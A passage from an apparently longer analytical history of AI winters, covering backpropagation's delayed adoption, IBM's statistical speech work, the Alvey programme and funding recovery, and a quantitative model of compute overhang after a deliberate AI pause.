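The mathematics was available by about 1970. That year Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described in a master's thesis how to work backwards through a long calculation to find how each intermediate step affects the result. Linnainmaa wanted to estimate the effect of rounding errors and did not discuss neural networks. Control engineers were using similar techniques, and a 1969 textbook by Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho included one.

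Paul Werbos made the connection with neural networks as a doctoral student at Harvard. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Werbos argued that real neurons vary their activity over a continuous range, and that a model that did the same would make it possible to calculate the slopes. Minsky was not interested. Minsky's recollection supports the outline of this story. Without being asked about Werbos, he told Olazaran that someone had thought of backpropagation early on, and that it had seemed impractical because it learned slowly and was likely to get stuck.

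Werbos then wrote a 20-page paper on training networks with several layers. According to Werbos, a Harvard scientist accepted that the method would work but said it was not enough for a doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch suggested using it to forecast nationalism. Werbos did this in the thesis he completed in 1974, which included only some remarks on neural networks. In 1981 he asked an official named Charles Smith to fund a project on networks but was turned down. Smith later helped to finance the San Diego group in which Rumelhart and Hinton worked. Werbos believes the idea reached them by word of mouth, but Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after they published. Olazaran leaves open whether the idea reached them this way.

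In the mid-1980s David Parker in the United States, Yann LeCun in France, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams all developed backpropagation, apparently independently. Rumelhart and colleagues did so by extending the learning rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had devised around 1960. Widrow had abandoned neural networks, but the rule had remained in use in signal processing, so at least one important result from before the halt was still available when researchers needed it.

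Papert thought that the 1986 demonstrations could have been done in 1970 "with ease", because they ran on small computers. Minsky said that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Olazaran doubts that the method was as obvious as Papert implied, since researchers in the early 1960s had tried to train hidden layers and failed. That objection is much weaker after 1974, because Werbos had worked out the method by then but could not interest anyone in it. The wait until 1986 was probably due more to lack of interest than to lack of knowledge. More interest would not necessarily have made neural networks useful twelve years earlier, because practical applications needed more data and computing power than anyone had in 1974.

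### Why some knowledge lasted

Fleck's account fits Freddy II best, because much of the know-how depended on a small team and one set of equipment. It fits Prolog and search poorly, because their developers had turned their skill into programs and courses that strangers could use. Knowledge survived best when people used it regularly for purposes that did not depend on AI's future, such as teaching a class or cleaning up the signal on a telephone line.

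Backpropagation does not fit Fleck's account. No team broke up and took the method with it, and two theses describing it sat in university libraries throughout. Neural network research in the 1970s lacked a community large enough for someone with the problem to meet someone with the solution. Once such a community existed, researchers rediscovered the method quickly. The San Diego group formed in 1981 and published its version five years later.

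These cases probably make the losses look smaller than they were. Historians can trace Prolog, Freddy and backpropagation because somebody wrote about them or put them in a museum. If a laboratory closed before anyone recorded its methods, there may be no evidence of what it knew.

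## What kept advancing while AI was out of favour

Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1970s. Both became cheap over the next forty years, with little of the funding coming from AI budgets. Businesses and consumers kept buying computers through both AI winters, and some groups outside mainstream AI kept working on problems such as speech.

### Speech recognition by counting words

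In the 1970s IBM's mainframes faced growing competition from smaller computers, and the company hoped speech recognition would give customers a new reason to buy powerful machines. Frederick Jelinek, who ran the research, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that he had earlier led a group at Cornell in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over noisy channels.

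Most AI researchers thought a program needed knowledge of the world to process language. In one of their examples, "flies" is a verb in "Time flies like an arrow" but a noun in "Fruit flies like a banana". They thought a program couldn't distinguish the two uses without the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't.

Jelinek's group replaced this knowledge with counting. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats the words as a hidden sequence that the program must infer from the sounds. The program learns from a large body of text how often each word follows another. Suppose a recording fits "there" and "their" equally well, and the previous word is "over". If the text contains "over there" 200 times and "over their" 50 times, the program rates "there" as four times as likely, without using the meaning of either word.

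Finding enough text was hard before electronic publishing. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, IBM's best source was its own archive of legal documents, 100 million words that the company had made machine-readable to defend itself against antitrust actions. By 1984, IBM's speech recognition system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

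IBM then applied the same approach to translation. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, dates the project to 1988 and describes it as "in opposition to linguistics and artificial intelligence". IBM trained its system on Hansard, the record of Canadian parliamentary debates, which is published in English and French. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing sentences.

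IBM and ARPA both funded work on speech recognition in the 1970s. ARPA cut its programme severely in about 1975, while IBM kept funding its group. IBM's success shows that progress in speech recognition was still possible in 1975, whatever ARPA's results suggested. It doesn't prove that ARPA's projects would have succeeded with more money, because IBM used different methods.

### Pearl's probabilistic networks

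Some of the progress happened inside AI. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, began as a specialist in heuristic search, but by the mid-1980s he was working on how programs could reason about uncertain facts. Expert systems did this crudely. Some gave each conclusion a confidence figure calculated from arbitrary rules.

Pearl's Bayesian networks used probability theory to update beliefs as evidence arrived. A network links each belief to the observations that bear on it. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of nights and a sprinkler runs, independently, on 10 percent. Either one always wets the lawn, and nothing else does. The lawn is then wet on 28 percent of mornings (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). When someone finds it wet, the probability of rain rises from 20 percent to 71 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.28). If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability falls back to 20 percent, because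 the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. An expert system with a rule that wet grass means rain would not make this correction unless somebody had also written a rule about sprinklers.

Pearl published a book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988, when DARPA was cutting its spending on AI. Within a few years, leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach, according to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. Haigh argues that the slump made room for new ideas because researchers had lost faith in the previously dominant methods.

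Pearl brought probability into a field that had mostly done without it, but his networks are not the ancestors of today's language models. People define what each link in his networks means, so the program can explain its conclusions. The numbers inside IBM's speech system or a neural network do not correspond to particular facts, and Pearl has dismissed current methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

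### Cheaper computers, digital data and graphics chips

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) puts the gain from Moore's law at 32-fold every ten years. At that rate, computing improved about 8,000-fold between 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper on backpropagation, and 2012. By the end of the 1990s, for example, an ordinary home computer could produce usable transcripts of continuous speech, a harder task than the one that had run overnight on IBM's mainframe.

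Much of the data, like IBM's court documents, was a by-product of other work. In the mid-1980s the US Postal Service wanted machines that could read ZIP codes, so it supplied Bell Labs with handwritten digits for training neural networks. Digits suited the computers of the time because there are only ten. Even so, the technology did not reach commercial cheque-reading machines until 1996. Later, the web offered researchers far more text and photographs than a laboratory could have collected. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet from web photographs and paid online workers to label them.

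The chips were developed for video games. To draw a scene, a graphics chip does the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic on large tables of numbers, so graphics chips suit it well. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. By then, sales to gamers had paid for much of the chips' development.

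### Old methods on new hardware: ImageNet 2012

The ImageNet contest gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. Programs could make five guesses about each test image, and an answer counted as wrong only if all five guesses missed. The best error rate fell from about 28 percent in 2010 to 26 percent in 2011, and then to 15 percent in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won. The 2012 runner-up, which did not use a neural network, did no better than the 2011 winner. AlexNet had trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for gamers.

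Most of AlexNet's method was old. It learned by backpropagation, and like the Bell Labs digit reader it used the same small sets of weights to scan every part of an image. But the Toronto team replaced the sigmoid curve, which is almost flat when a unit is fully on or off, with a newer, simpler function that let the network learn several times faster.

The other teams had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, so data and hardware alone don't explain the result. Toronto also had people who had kept working on neural networks while most of the field ignored the approach, and only a group with those skills was ready to use the overhang.

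### A simple model of overhang

A simple model can estimate how much overhang, or unused potential, a pause would leave. It treats effective compute as the product of three factors: the money spent on computing, the computing power each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. The model measures growth in powers of ten, so that multiplying the factors becomes adding. It uses five quantities:

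- h is the yearly growth in computing power per dollar.
- a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency.
- k is the yearly growth in spending.
- s is the share of algorithmic progress that continues during the halt.
- T is the length of the halt in years.

A value of 0.5, for example, means growth of 10^0.5, or about 3.2-fold, a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so *a* is about 0.23 for that task.

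If developers restart with the same budget they had before the halt, their effective compute has jumped by

(h + s·a)T

powers of ten. Without the halt it would have grown by (k + h + a)T, so they are behind the old trend by the difference:

(k + (1 − s)a)T

For a five-year halt with h = 0.12, a = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the jump is (0.12 + 0.125) × 5 = 1.225 powers of ten, so developers would return with about 17 times as much effective compute as when they stopped. If spending had been growing at k = 0.5, the shortfall is (0.5 + 0.375) × 5 = 4.375 powers of ten, so they would have about 1/24,000 of the effective compute they would have had without the halt.

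Gan's figure of a fourfold gain in computing power from a one-year halt is much higher because Gan in effect assumes that the laboratory keeps increasing its spending on computing during the halt. With h = 0.12, a year of better hardware alone adds only about a third.

### Current rates of progress

The firmest recent estimate is for hardware. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI chips have gained 49 percent in performance per dollar each year since 2023, so h is about 0.17. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49 percent a year. But the gains come in bursts. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then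 roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. A one-year pause could therefore fall between bursts or include a whole one.

Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, which makes k about 0.54. Multiplying this cost growth by the hardware gain gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports separately.

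Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small language models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year, and better text contributed more than better model designs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests and found that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which includes improvements made after a model's initial training, is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of two- to 50-fold. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's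 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which follows the models that reach each level of ability with the least computation.

The table applies these estimates to a five-year halt, with h = 0.17, k = 0.54 and s = 0.25.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | a | Jump on restart | Shortfall against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 0.20 | 13-fold | 2,800-fold |
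| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 0.32 | 18-fold | 7,900-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 0.78 | 67-fold | 420,000-fold |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 | 126-fold | 2.8 million-fold |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.76 | 1,100-fold | 2 billion-fold |

The jumps in the table differ greatly in size, but each is worth about 1.2 years of normal progress. With Epoch AI's figures, effective compute normally grows by 0.54 + 0.17 + 1.0 = 1.71 powers of ten a year, so the jump of 2.1 powers of ten, for example, equals 2.1 / 1.71, or about 1.2 years. After a five-year halt, developers would gain a little over a year's progress at once and remain almost four years behind.

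This result depends heavily on s, which nobody has measured. With Epoch AI's value of a, the jump equals half a year of normal progress if all algorithmic work stops (s = 0) and 3.4 years if all of it continues (s = 1). The AI winters include examples of both. Research on training hidden layers almost stopped for part of the 1970s, while IBM's speech group carried on as before.

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect a low s. In their experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about eight times as efficient as an older type of network at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They estimate that two changes of this kind, which help more as models grow, account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain (measured in powers of ten). If so, a halt in large training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers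 would find such improvements harder to discover and would benefit little from them. Ho warns that this conclusion extrapolates from small experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times as much computation.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of improvement depends on the method used as the starting point. One recent design shows an improvement of 63 percent a year over older networks but none over ordinary Transformers. Developers who restart after a pause would begin with the best methods they had when they stopped, so rates measured against the methods of 2012 probably overstate the jump.

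The figures in the shortfall column are also too high, because they assume that spending would have kept growing 3.5-fold a year, or 525-fold over five years. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Growing 525-fold from there would take one company's spending to about $21 trillion a year. Spending would have had to slow down even without a pause, so a pause would set progress back less than the table implies.

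### Would a pause end in a dangerous jump?

The main worry about overhang is how fast AI would advance after a pause. If more than a year's progress arrived at once, safety researchers would have less time to study each new system, and society less time to adapt to it. Steady progress might then be safer than a pause followed by a rush.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes the claim that overhang would make a pause do more harm than good from the weaker claim that a pause would help less than its supporters expect. The argument from overhang risk often conflates the two. The model supports the weaker claim, since the jump cancels about a quarter of the delay. The stronger claim also requires showing that a sudden year of progress does more harm than almost four years of delay does good.

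Estimates of the jump can easily be too high. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* suggested that a dollar might buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of gaming cards, each four times better than the last. At the rate Epoch AI measured, a dollar would buy only 3.3 times as much after three years.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for such jumps, in which something external stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up. It found only one case that came close. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939 because of the war, and no car improved on it significantly until 1963. Jet engines had meanwhile become powerful, and private buyers could get them once jet airliners were in service. Jet-powered cars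 then raised the record rapidly for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend, and progress stopped again.

Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because the next design needed three technical changes at once. Industry in general improved while Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, but people drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. AI Impacts concluded that progress after an AI pause would probably resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

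This is useful but not strong evidence against treating a jump as the normal outcome. Governments rarely stop a technology and then fully release it, so few of the graphs could have shown a jump. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog also argues that research on the technology itself limits progress in many fields, whereas AI may depend mostly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AlexNet supports this objection. Its error rate was a sharp break from the previous two years, and it relied on hardware that had improved without any help from neural networks.

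AI Impacts' best reply concerns who pays for the hardware. Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved regardless of what happened to the land speed record. Neural networks were in a similar position in 2012, when gamers bought most graphics chips, but they no longer are. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about 93 percent, with AI driving the demand. If a pause removed much of that demand, Nvidia would have less money and less reason to develop better AI chips. Halving h would cut the hardware part of a five-year jump from about sevenfold to less than threefold.

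Investors might also leave. AI Impacts argues that even a temporary ban would weaken the hype that attracts money and talent to a new technology. If developers restarted with a tenth of their old budget, a 126-fold jump would shrink to about 13-fold.

However, if a pause stopped companies from training new models but let them keep selling access to existing ones, they might keep buying chips to serve their customers. They could then switch those chips to training when the pause ended. In the extreme case, spending on chips grows at its full rate throughout, and the jump after five years is (0.54 + 0.17 + 0.25) × 5 = 4.8 powers of ten, or about 63,000-fold. People worried about overhang have most reason to fear this outcome. The kind of pause that *We're not ready* describes is meant to prevent it by also stopping companies from building more of the hardware. Developers would then have to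 build that hardware before they could train much larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so much of the hardware gain would arrive gradually.

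## What brought the money back and how long recovery took

Large new funding for British AI came in 1983, about ten years after the Lighthill report, through the Alvey programme. The immediate prompt for the programme was a conference in Tokyo.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Alvey programme

At that conference, in 1981, Japan presented its Fifth Generation project, named for a new kind of computer that would follow four generations built from valves, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The project combined parallel computers, which use many processors at once, with logic programming, the approach behind Prolog. The two suit each other because a logic program often has several rules it could try next, and separate processors can try them at the same time. Ostler (1990) writes in *The Alvey Programme* that hardware design and logic programming always led the project,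 and that programs containing expert knowledge were only one possible application. Ostler had worked at Fujitsu's laboratories in Tokyo and later helped to run British government research in this area.

Luke Georghiou, who helped evaluate the Alvey programme, says people in Britain saw Japanese work on parallel computing as a threat to their own industry. Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, blames Britain's slow response on battles between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers. A committee under John Alvey broke the deadlock with a report in 1982, and the programme began in June 1983.

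Its budget was £350 million over five years, or about £940 million in 2018 money. The government paid £200 million of this and companies paid the rest. AI was one of four areas of information technology that it funded, alongside chips, software engineering and how people interact with computers, so AI received much less than the total.

The AI part was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Georghiou writes that a group of leading AI academics chose this clumsy phrase to avoid the taint of the Lighthill report and the loose label "expert systems". They divided the subject into knowledge-based systems, vision, speech and language, and logic programming. Ten years earlier, Lighthill had dismissed much of the British work on language as part of category B.

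### The review of October 1982

In October 1982, while the government was considering Alvey's report, the research council that had commissioned Lighthill, by now called SERC, received a review of British AI from Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who wanted to strengthen Edinburgh. Their support for Edinburgh is hard to dismiss as favoritism, because Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973 and Lighthill had acknowledged Swinnerton-Dyer's help.

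John Kingman, SERC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill that month. In the reply, which Agar found among Lighthill's papers, Lighthill claimed that the 1973 report had helped Edinburgh. He blamed the earlier difficulties for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and added that Michie had just accepted an offer of early retirement. He suggested that Kingman could check all this with the university's principal.

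Lighthill had a point about the quarrels, and the reorganised department later produced the Prolog compiler. But the department began to grow rapidly only after Lighthill wrote the letter. The reorganisation may have made the remaining researchers more productive, but it did not give the department the staff it needed.

### Foreign rivalry and working expert systems

Arnold (1989) writes that the Japanese project directly stimulated Alvey's AI work, an attempt to regain Britain's earlier strength in the field. Howe, who led the Edinburgh department at the time, gives more credit to successful applications of AI, especially expert systems, and says they had already worn away the effect of the Lighthill report.

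Working expert systems cannot fully explain why funding returned, because Dendral and Mycin already existed in the 1970s and neither brought much money to British AI. The commercial evidence improved after DEC began using XCON in 1980, but this was at almost the same time as the Japanese announcement, so it is hard to separate the two causes by date.

American AI had not gone through a general slump in the 1970s, yet DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing in the same year that Alvey began. Because Britain and the United States had such different recent histories, they were probably reacting to the same thing. Both had seen XCON and the Japanese plans, but neither needed a national programme to buy expert systems, because companies were already buying them.

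Britain may have spent more on AI partly because its officials misread what Japan was doing. Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey programme until 1987, believed that knowledge-based systems led the Fifth Generation project, but Ostler says he was wrong. Rivalry alone does not explain why AI got a share of the British money, because a government simply copying Japan could have spent everything on chips and parallel computers. Ostler also accepts that the British response was more than a panic over the Tokyo conference. AI academics had proposals ready, and large electronics companies wanted the programme too. Georghiou repeats a story that Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, talked Margaret Thatcher into it against her instincts.

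Rivalry with Japan probably determined when the money came and how much. Expert systems made it respectable to spend some of it on AI. Without that rivalry, SERC might still have acted on the 1982 review, but upgrading one department would have cost far less than a national programme.

### Too few specialists

Edinburgh used the new money to hire, and its AI department grew from four academic staff to 15. The department expanded in robotics, knowledge-based systems, mathematical reasoning and natural language. In 1984 it also helped launch a centre for speech technology, with five years of major Alvey funding for a project on recognising continuous speech.

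British companies were meanwhile sending the department many requests for technical help. Howe recalls that it was too small to handle them, so in July 1983 he set up a separate non-profit body, the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute. Over its first ten years the institute employed about 20 technical staff and had a turnover of just under £1 million a year. Williams and colleagues note that Michie co-founded another centre, the Turing Institute in Glasgow, also in 1983. All these organisations needed experienced people at the same time, but the field had trained few in the previous ten years.

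Georghiou reports that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff held back Alvey projects across Britain. The programme did little to increase the supply of staff. Thatcher's government disliked subsidising anything close to the market, so it limited Alvey to early-stage research that competing companies could share, and neglected training.

Universities did more of this themselves. Edinburgh's new master's course was the quickest remedy, since it could produce 200 or more people during Alvey's five years. New undergraduate degrees were too slow. Edinburgh launched its joint degree in AI and computer science in 1987–88 with money from the universities' funding body. A student who entered that year and took the usual four years would have graduated after most Alvey projects had finished.

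Researchers who had emigrated were another quick source of staff. Stansell writes that the Alvey programme won praise for luring top scientists back to Britain. This is encouraging but weak evidence that AI researchers returned, because the remark covers all of Alvey and may refer mostly to microelectronics. Any who returned brought experience that a new graduate would have taken years to acquire.

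Despite these obstacles, Arnold and Georghiou both conclude that Alvey strengthened the academic research community. This was presumably in part because projects hired research assistants who learned on the job. Industry gained less, and academics complained that few of their partner companies were willing or able to use the results.

As in the early 1970s, AI researchers had trouble getting the computers they wanted. Alvey's managers bought them an untried GEC machine, the Series 63, because it was British. Oakley later called this an expensive mistake, and AI researchers suffered more from it than software engineers did. One project fell behind because its contract required British hardware. Georghiou says people compared that hardware to a Trabant when they could have had a Ferrari.

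### The money stops again

Alvey gave British AI both a definite restart date and an end date. The government provided an average of £40 million a year for five years. The successor programme had less than £60 million over three years, or under £20 million a year, and put tighter limits on payments to companies. Ostler says the government cut off 90 percent of the funds for collaboration within Britain. These budgets imply a fall of only a little over half, so Ostler may have been counting only some kinds of project.

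Oakley remembered the AI strategy as a ten-year plan. Ostler, who took over the area in 1988, found that nobody in the office still saw it that way. He argues that it is self-defeating to build up a research community and then leave its members unsure whether anyone still values their work. Georghiou thinks Alvey's disappointing commercial results contributed to Britain's second AI winter.

Edinburgh kept much of what it had gained. Its computing departments, including AI, shared the top rating in the national research assessments of 1989 and 1992. The AI department ended in 1998 only because the university merged it with computer science and cognitive science.

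### A slow recovery after the second winter

The second winter in the United States ended without a program like Alvey. DARPA restored much of its basic AI budget for 1991, about four years after the peak, but businesses stayed away for much longer. The accounts of AAAI, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, show how quickly they left. The table gives AAAI's surplus from each activity after direct costs. The 1987 figures come from Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, and the 1992 figures come from AAAI (1993).

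| Activity | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade exhibits | $380,086 | $11,093 |
| Tutorials | $594,434 | $87,283 |
| Main conference | $274,690 | $75,207 |
| Memberships | $319,208 | $306,285 |

AAAI's surplus from exhibits fell by 97 percent, and its council attributed the lost revenue to companies turning to other areas. Membership income looks stable only because AAAI had raised its ordinary fee from $25 to $40. The council noted in March 1993 that the number of members had been falling for two years.

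AAAI survived on what it had saved during the boom. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls finding professional managers to invest the income that expert systems had brought in. In 1992, the association would have made a loss without about $465,000 in interest, dividends and gains on securities. It still gave away about $200,000 in grants and scholarships that year. The amount was small compared with a DARPA budget, but some of it paid for students to attend conferences when research grants were hard to get.

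In an online discussion in August 1992, Steven Vere complained that AI magazines carried almost no job advertisements and that hardly anyone was recruiting at AAAI's conferences. Desimone (1992) answered that large American companies were cutting fundamental AI research but doing more applied work, and that many more people now had experience in AI. These accounts could both be true, since a company that wanted an application might hire a programmer without advertising for an AI researcher. According to *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005), researchers were still worrying in 1993–95 about an AI "winter".

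By 1999 AAAI thought the winter was over. It described that year as a great time to be in AI, with rising funding and more jobs in universities, government and industry. AAAI gave no figures, and it had reason to sound optimistic because it was promoting its own conference. But if it was even roughly right, money had begun to return more than ten years before conference attendance regained its peak.

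The later money came from many buyers who wanted particular products. Haigh describes several of them in Communications of the ACM. By the early 2000s, iRobot, founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students, had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into homes. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft with two graduate students, and within months their neural network matched a speech system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon used it on Android phones. Investors rushed in after neural networks won ImageNet and other contests in the early 2010s. Because these buyers acted separately, the second recovery has no starting date as clear as June 1983.

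### How conference attendance fell and recovered

Haigh dates the winter by combined attendance at AI conferences, which dropped sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered in the early 2010s. The numbers probably come from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, which charts attendance at large conferences from 1984 onwards.

That series counts a conference as large if it drew more than 3,000 people in 2019, so it selects conferences by how successful they later became. This leaves out smaller meetings such as the main European one, which had 598 participants in 1994 according to EurAI (1994). The series also includes estimates, because the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met only in odd-numbered years until 2014. AI Index filled each gap with the average attendance of the conferences on either side, so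 part of the 1986 peak is an estimate based on 1985 and 1987.

More recent figures allow a rough check on the size of the peak. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* counts 27,396 people at six of the seven largest conferences in 2018, after average growth of 21 percent a year since 2011. At that rate, attendance would have been about 7,200 in 2011 and 10,600 in 2013. If it passed its old record in those years, as Haigh's dates suggest, the record was between about 7,000 and 11,000. This fits AAAI's report at the time that its 1988 conference alone, two years after the combined peak, had 5,588 paying participants and another 1,731 people staffing exhibits.

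Many of those people were not researchers. Research scientists made up 14 percent of the 1988 participants, and deans, professors and teachers another 8 percent. Engineers, managers, programmers and consultants were much more numerous, although about a quarter of participants did not give an occupation. Attendance could therefore have halved without any scientists leaving. It is a good measure of how many people were interested enough in AI to travel to a conference, but it exaggerates the fall in research.

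The number of papers submitted to conferences is a closer measure of research. Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues (1986) report that AAAI received 817 papers that year, about twice as many as in 1984. A conference database at RWTH Aachen lists 400 for 1999, 469 for 2002 and 453 for 2004, apparently also counting submissions. By these figures, AAAI submissions had fallen by about half by 1999 and had recovered only slightly by 2004. But many of the missing papers had probably gone to specialist conferences, which researchers in areas such as machine learning increasingly had.

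The growth in attendance since then is hard to compare with the 1980s because Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) includes people who join online, which was not possible in 1986. This does not affect Haigh's recovery date, since most online participation came later.

### Recovery times compared

The table lists these figures alongside the measures mentioned in the history of each slump. Recovery time runs from a measure's earlier peak, or from the last award, until the measure returned to that level.

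| Measure | What happened | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| **1970s** | | |
| SIGART membership | Almost tripled between 1973 and 1978 | No decline |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in print | Rose steadily from 1970 to 1980 | No decline |
| Academic staff in AI at Edinburgh | Four in 1979, growing to 15 after 1983 | At least 10 years |
| Turing Awards for AI | None between 1975 and 1994 | 19 years |
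| **After the expert-systems boom** | | |
| DARPA's basic AI budget | Peaked in 1987, largely restored for 1991 | About 4 years, but incomplete |
| Papers submitted to AAAI | 817 in 1986, 400 in 1999, 453 in 2004 | More than 18 years |
| Turing Awards for AI | None between 1994 and 2011 | 17 years |
| Mentions in print | Less than a third of the peak by 2010, still falling | More than 20 years |
| Attendance at large AI conferences | Peaked in 1986, lowest around 1999 | About 25 years |

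Some of these rows are more reliable than others. The Edinburgh figure is the time from the Lighthill report to the start of the Alvey expansion. Howe gives no staff total for the years before 1973, so it is unclear exactly when the department regained its earlier size.

The awards are the weakest evidence of the state of the field. Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy won the Turing Award in 1994 for building large AI systems, after the market for expert systems had collapsed. Judea Pearl won it in 2011 for work he had largely published by 1988.

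The measures that took longest to recover, such as attendance at AI conferences, depend on AI's popularity. Budgets and academic posts could grow again within a few years of a decision to fund them, as they did at DARPA and Edinburgh. Managers and programmers had no reason to return to AI conferences until AI was useful to their employers again.

### The old programme or a new one

In Britain, the research that restarted in 1983 mostly continued earlier work. Edinburgh's robotics group returned to automated assembly, the problem tackled earlier with the Freddy II robot, this time using a cheap commercial arm and working with industry. Its mathematical reasoning group continued the department's research on how to guide a program's search for proofs. Only ten years had passed, and the same people were still there to lead some of the work.

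AI conference attendance returned to its old level in the early 2010s, but the field had changed greatly. In 1986, two general conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, dominated AI. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the time attendance recovered, researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. In 2019 the largest was NeurIPS, founded in 1987 as a meeting on neural networks, with 13,500 attendees. IJCAI drew 3,015 that year, little more than half of AAAI's 1988 attendance.

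This outcome would have been hard to predict in the middle of the slump, and a funder who wanted to back the eventual winner would have had little evidence to guide them. Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, thought traditional AI had stalled and wanted robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, as insects do. Other researchers bred programs by combining parts of the best performers. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial life, which covered both ideas, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. Artificial life soon faded as a separate movement. The leading new textbook in 1995, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

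Symbolic AI survived but never dominated the field again, and the people whose work replaced it often did not think of themselves as AI researchers. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested.

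## How a deliberate pause would differ from a winter

In the AI winters, funders and customers each decided to withdraw, at different times and for different reasons, and they could return without anyone's permission. A deliberate pause needs rules about what developers must stop and when they may start again. Proposals since 2023 differ widely on both.

### From six months to a permanent ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research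 could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market. The letter did not say what should happen if the rules were not ready after six months. None of the leading laboratories paused training such systems.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The prohibition would have no fixed length and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely, and strong public support for doing so. More than 134,000 people have signed the appeal.

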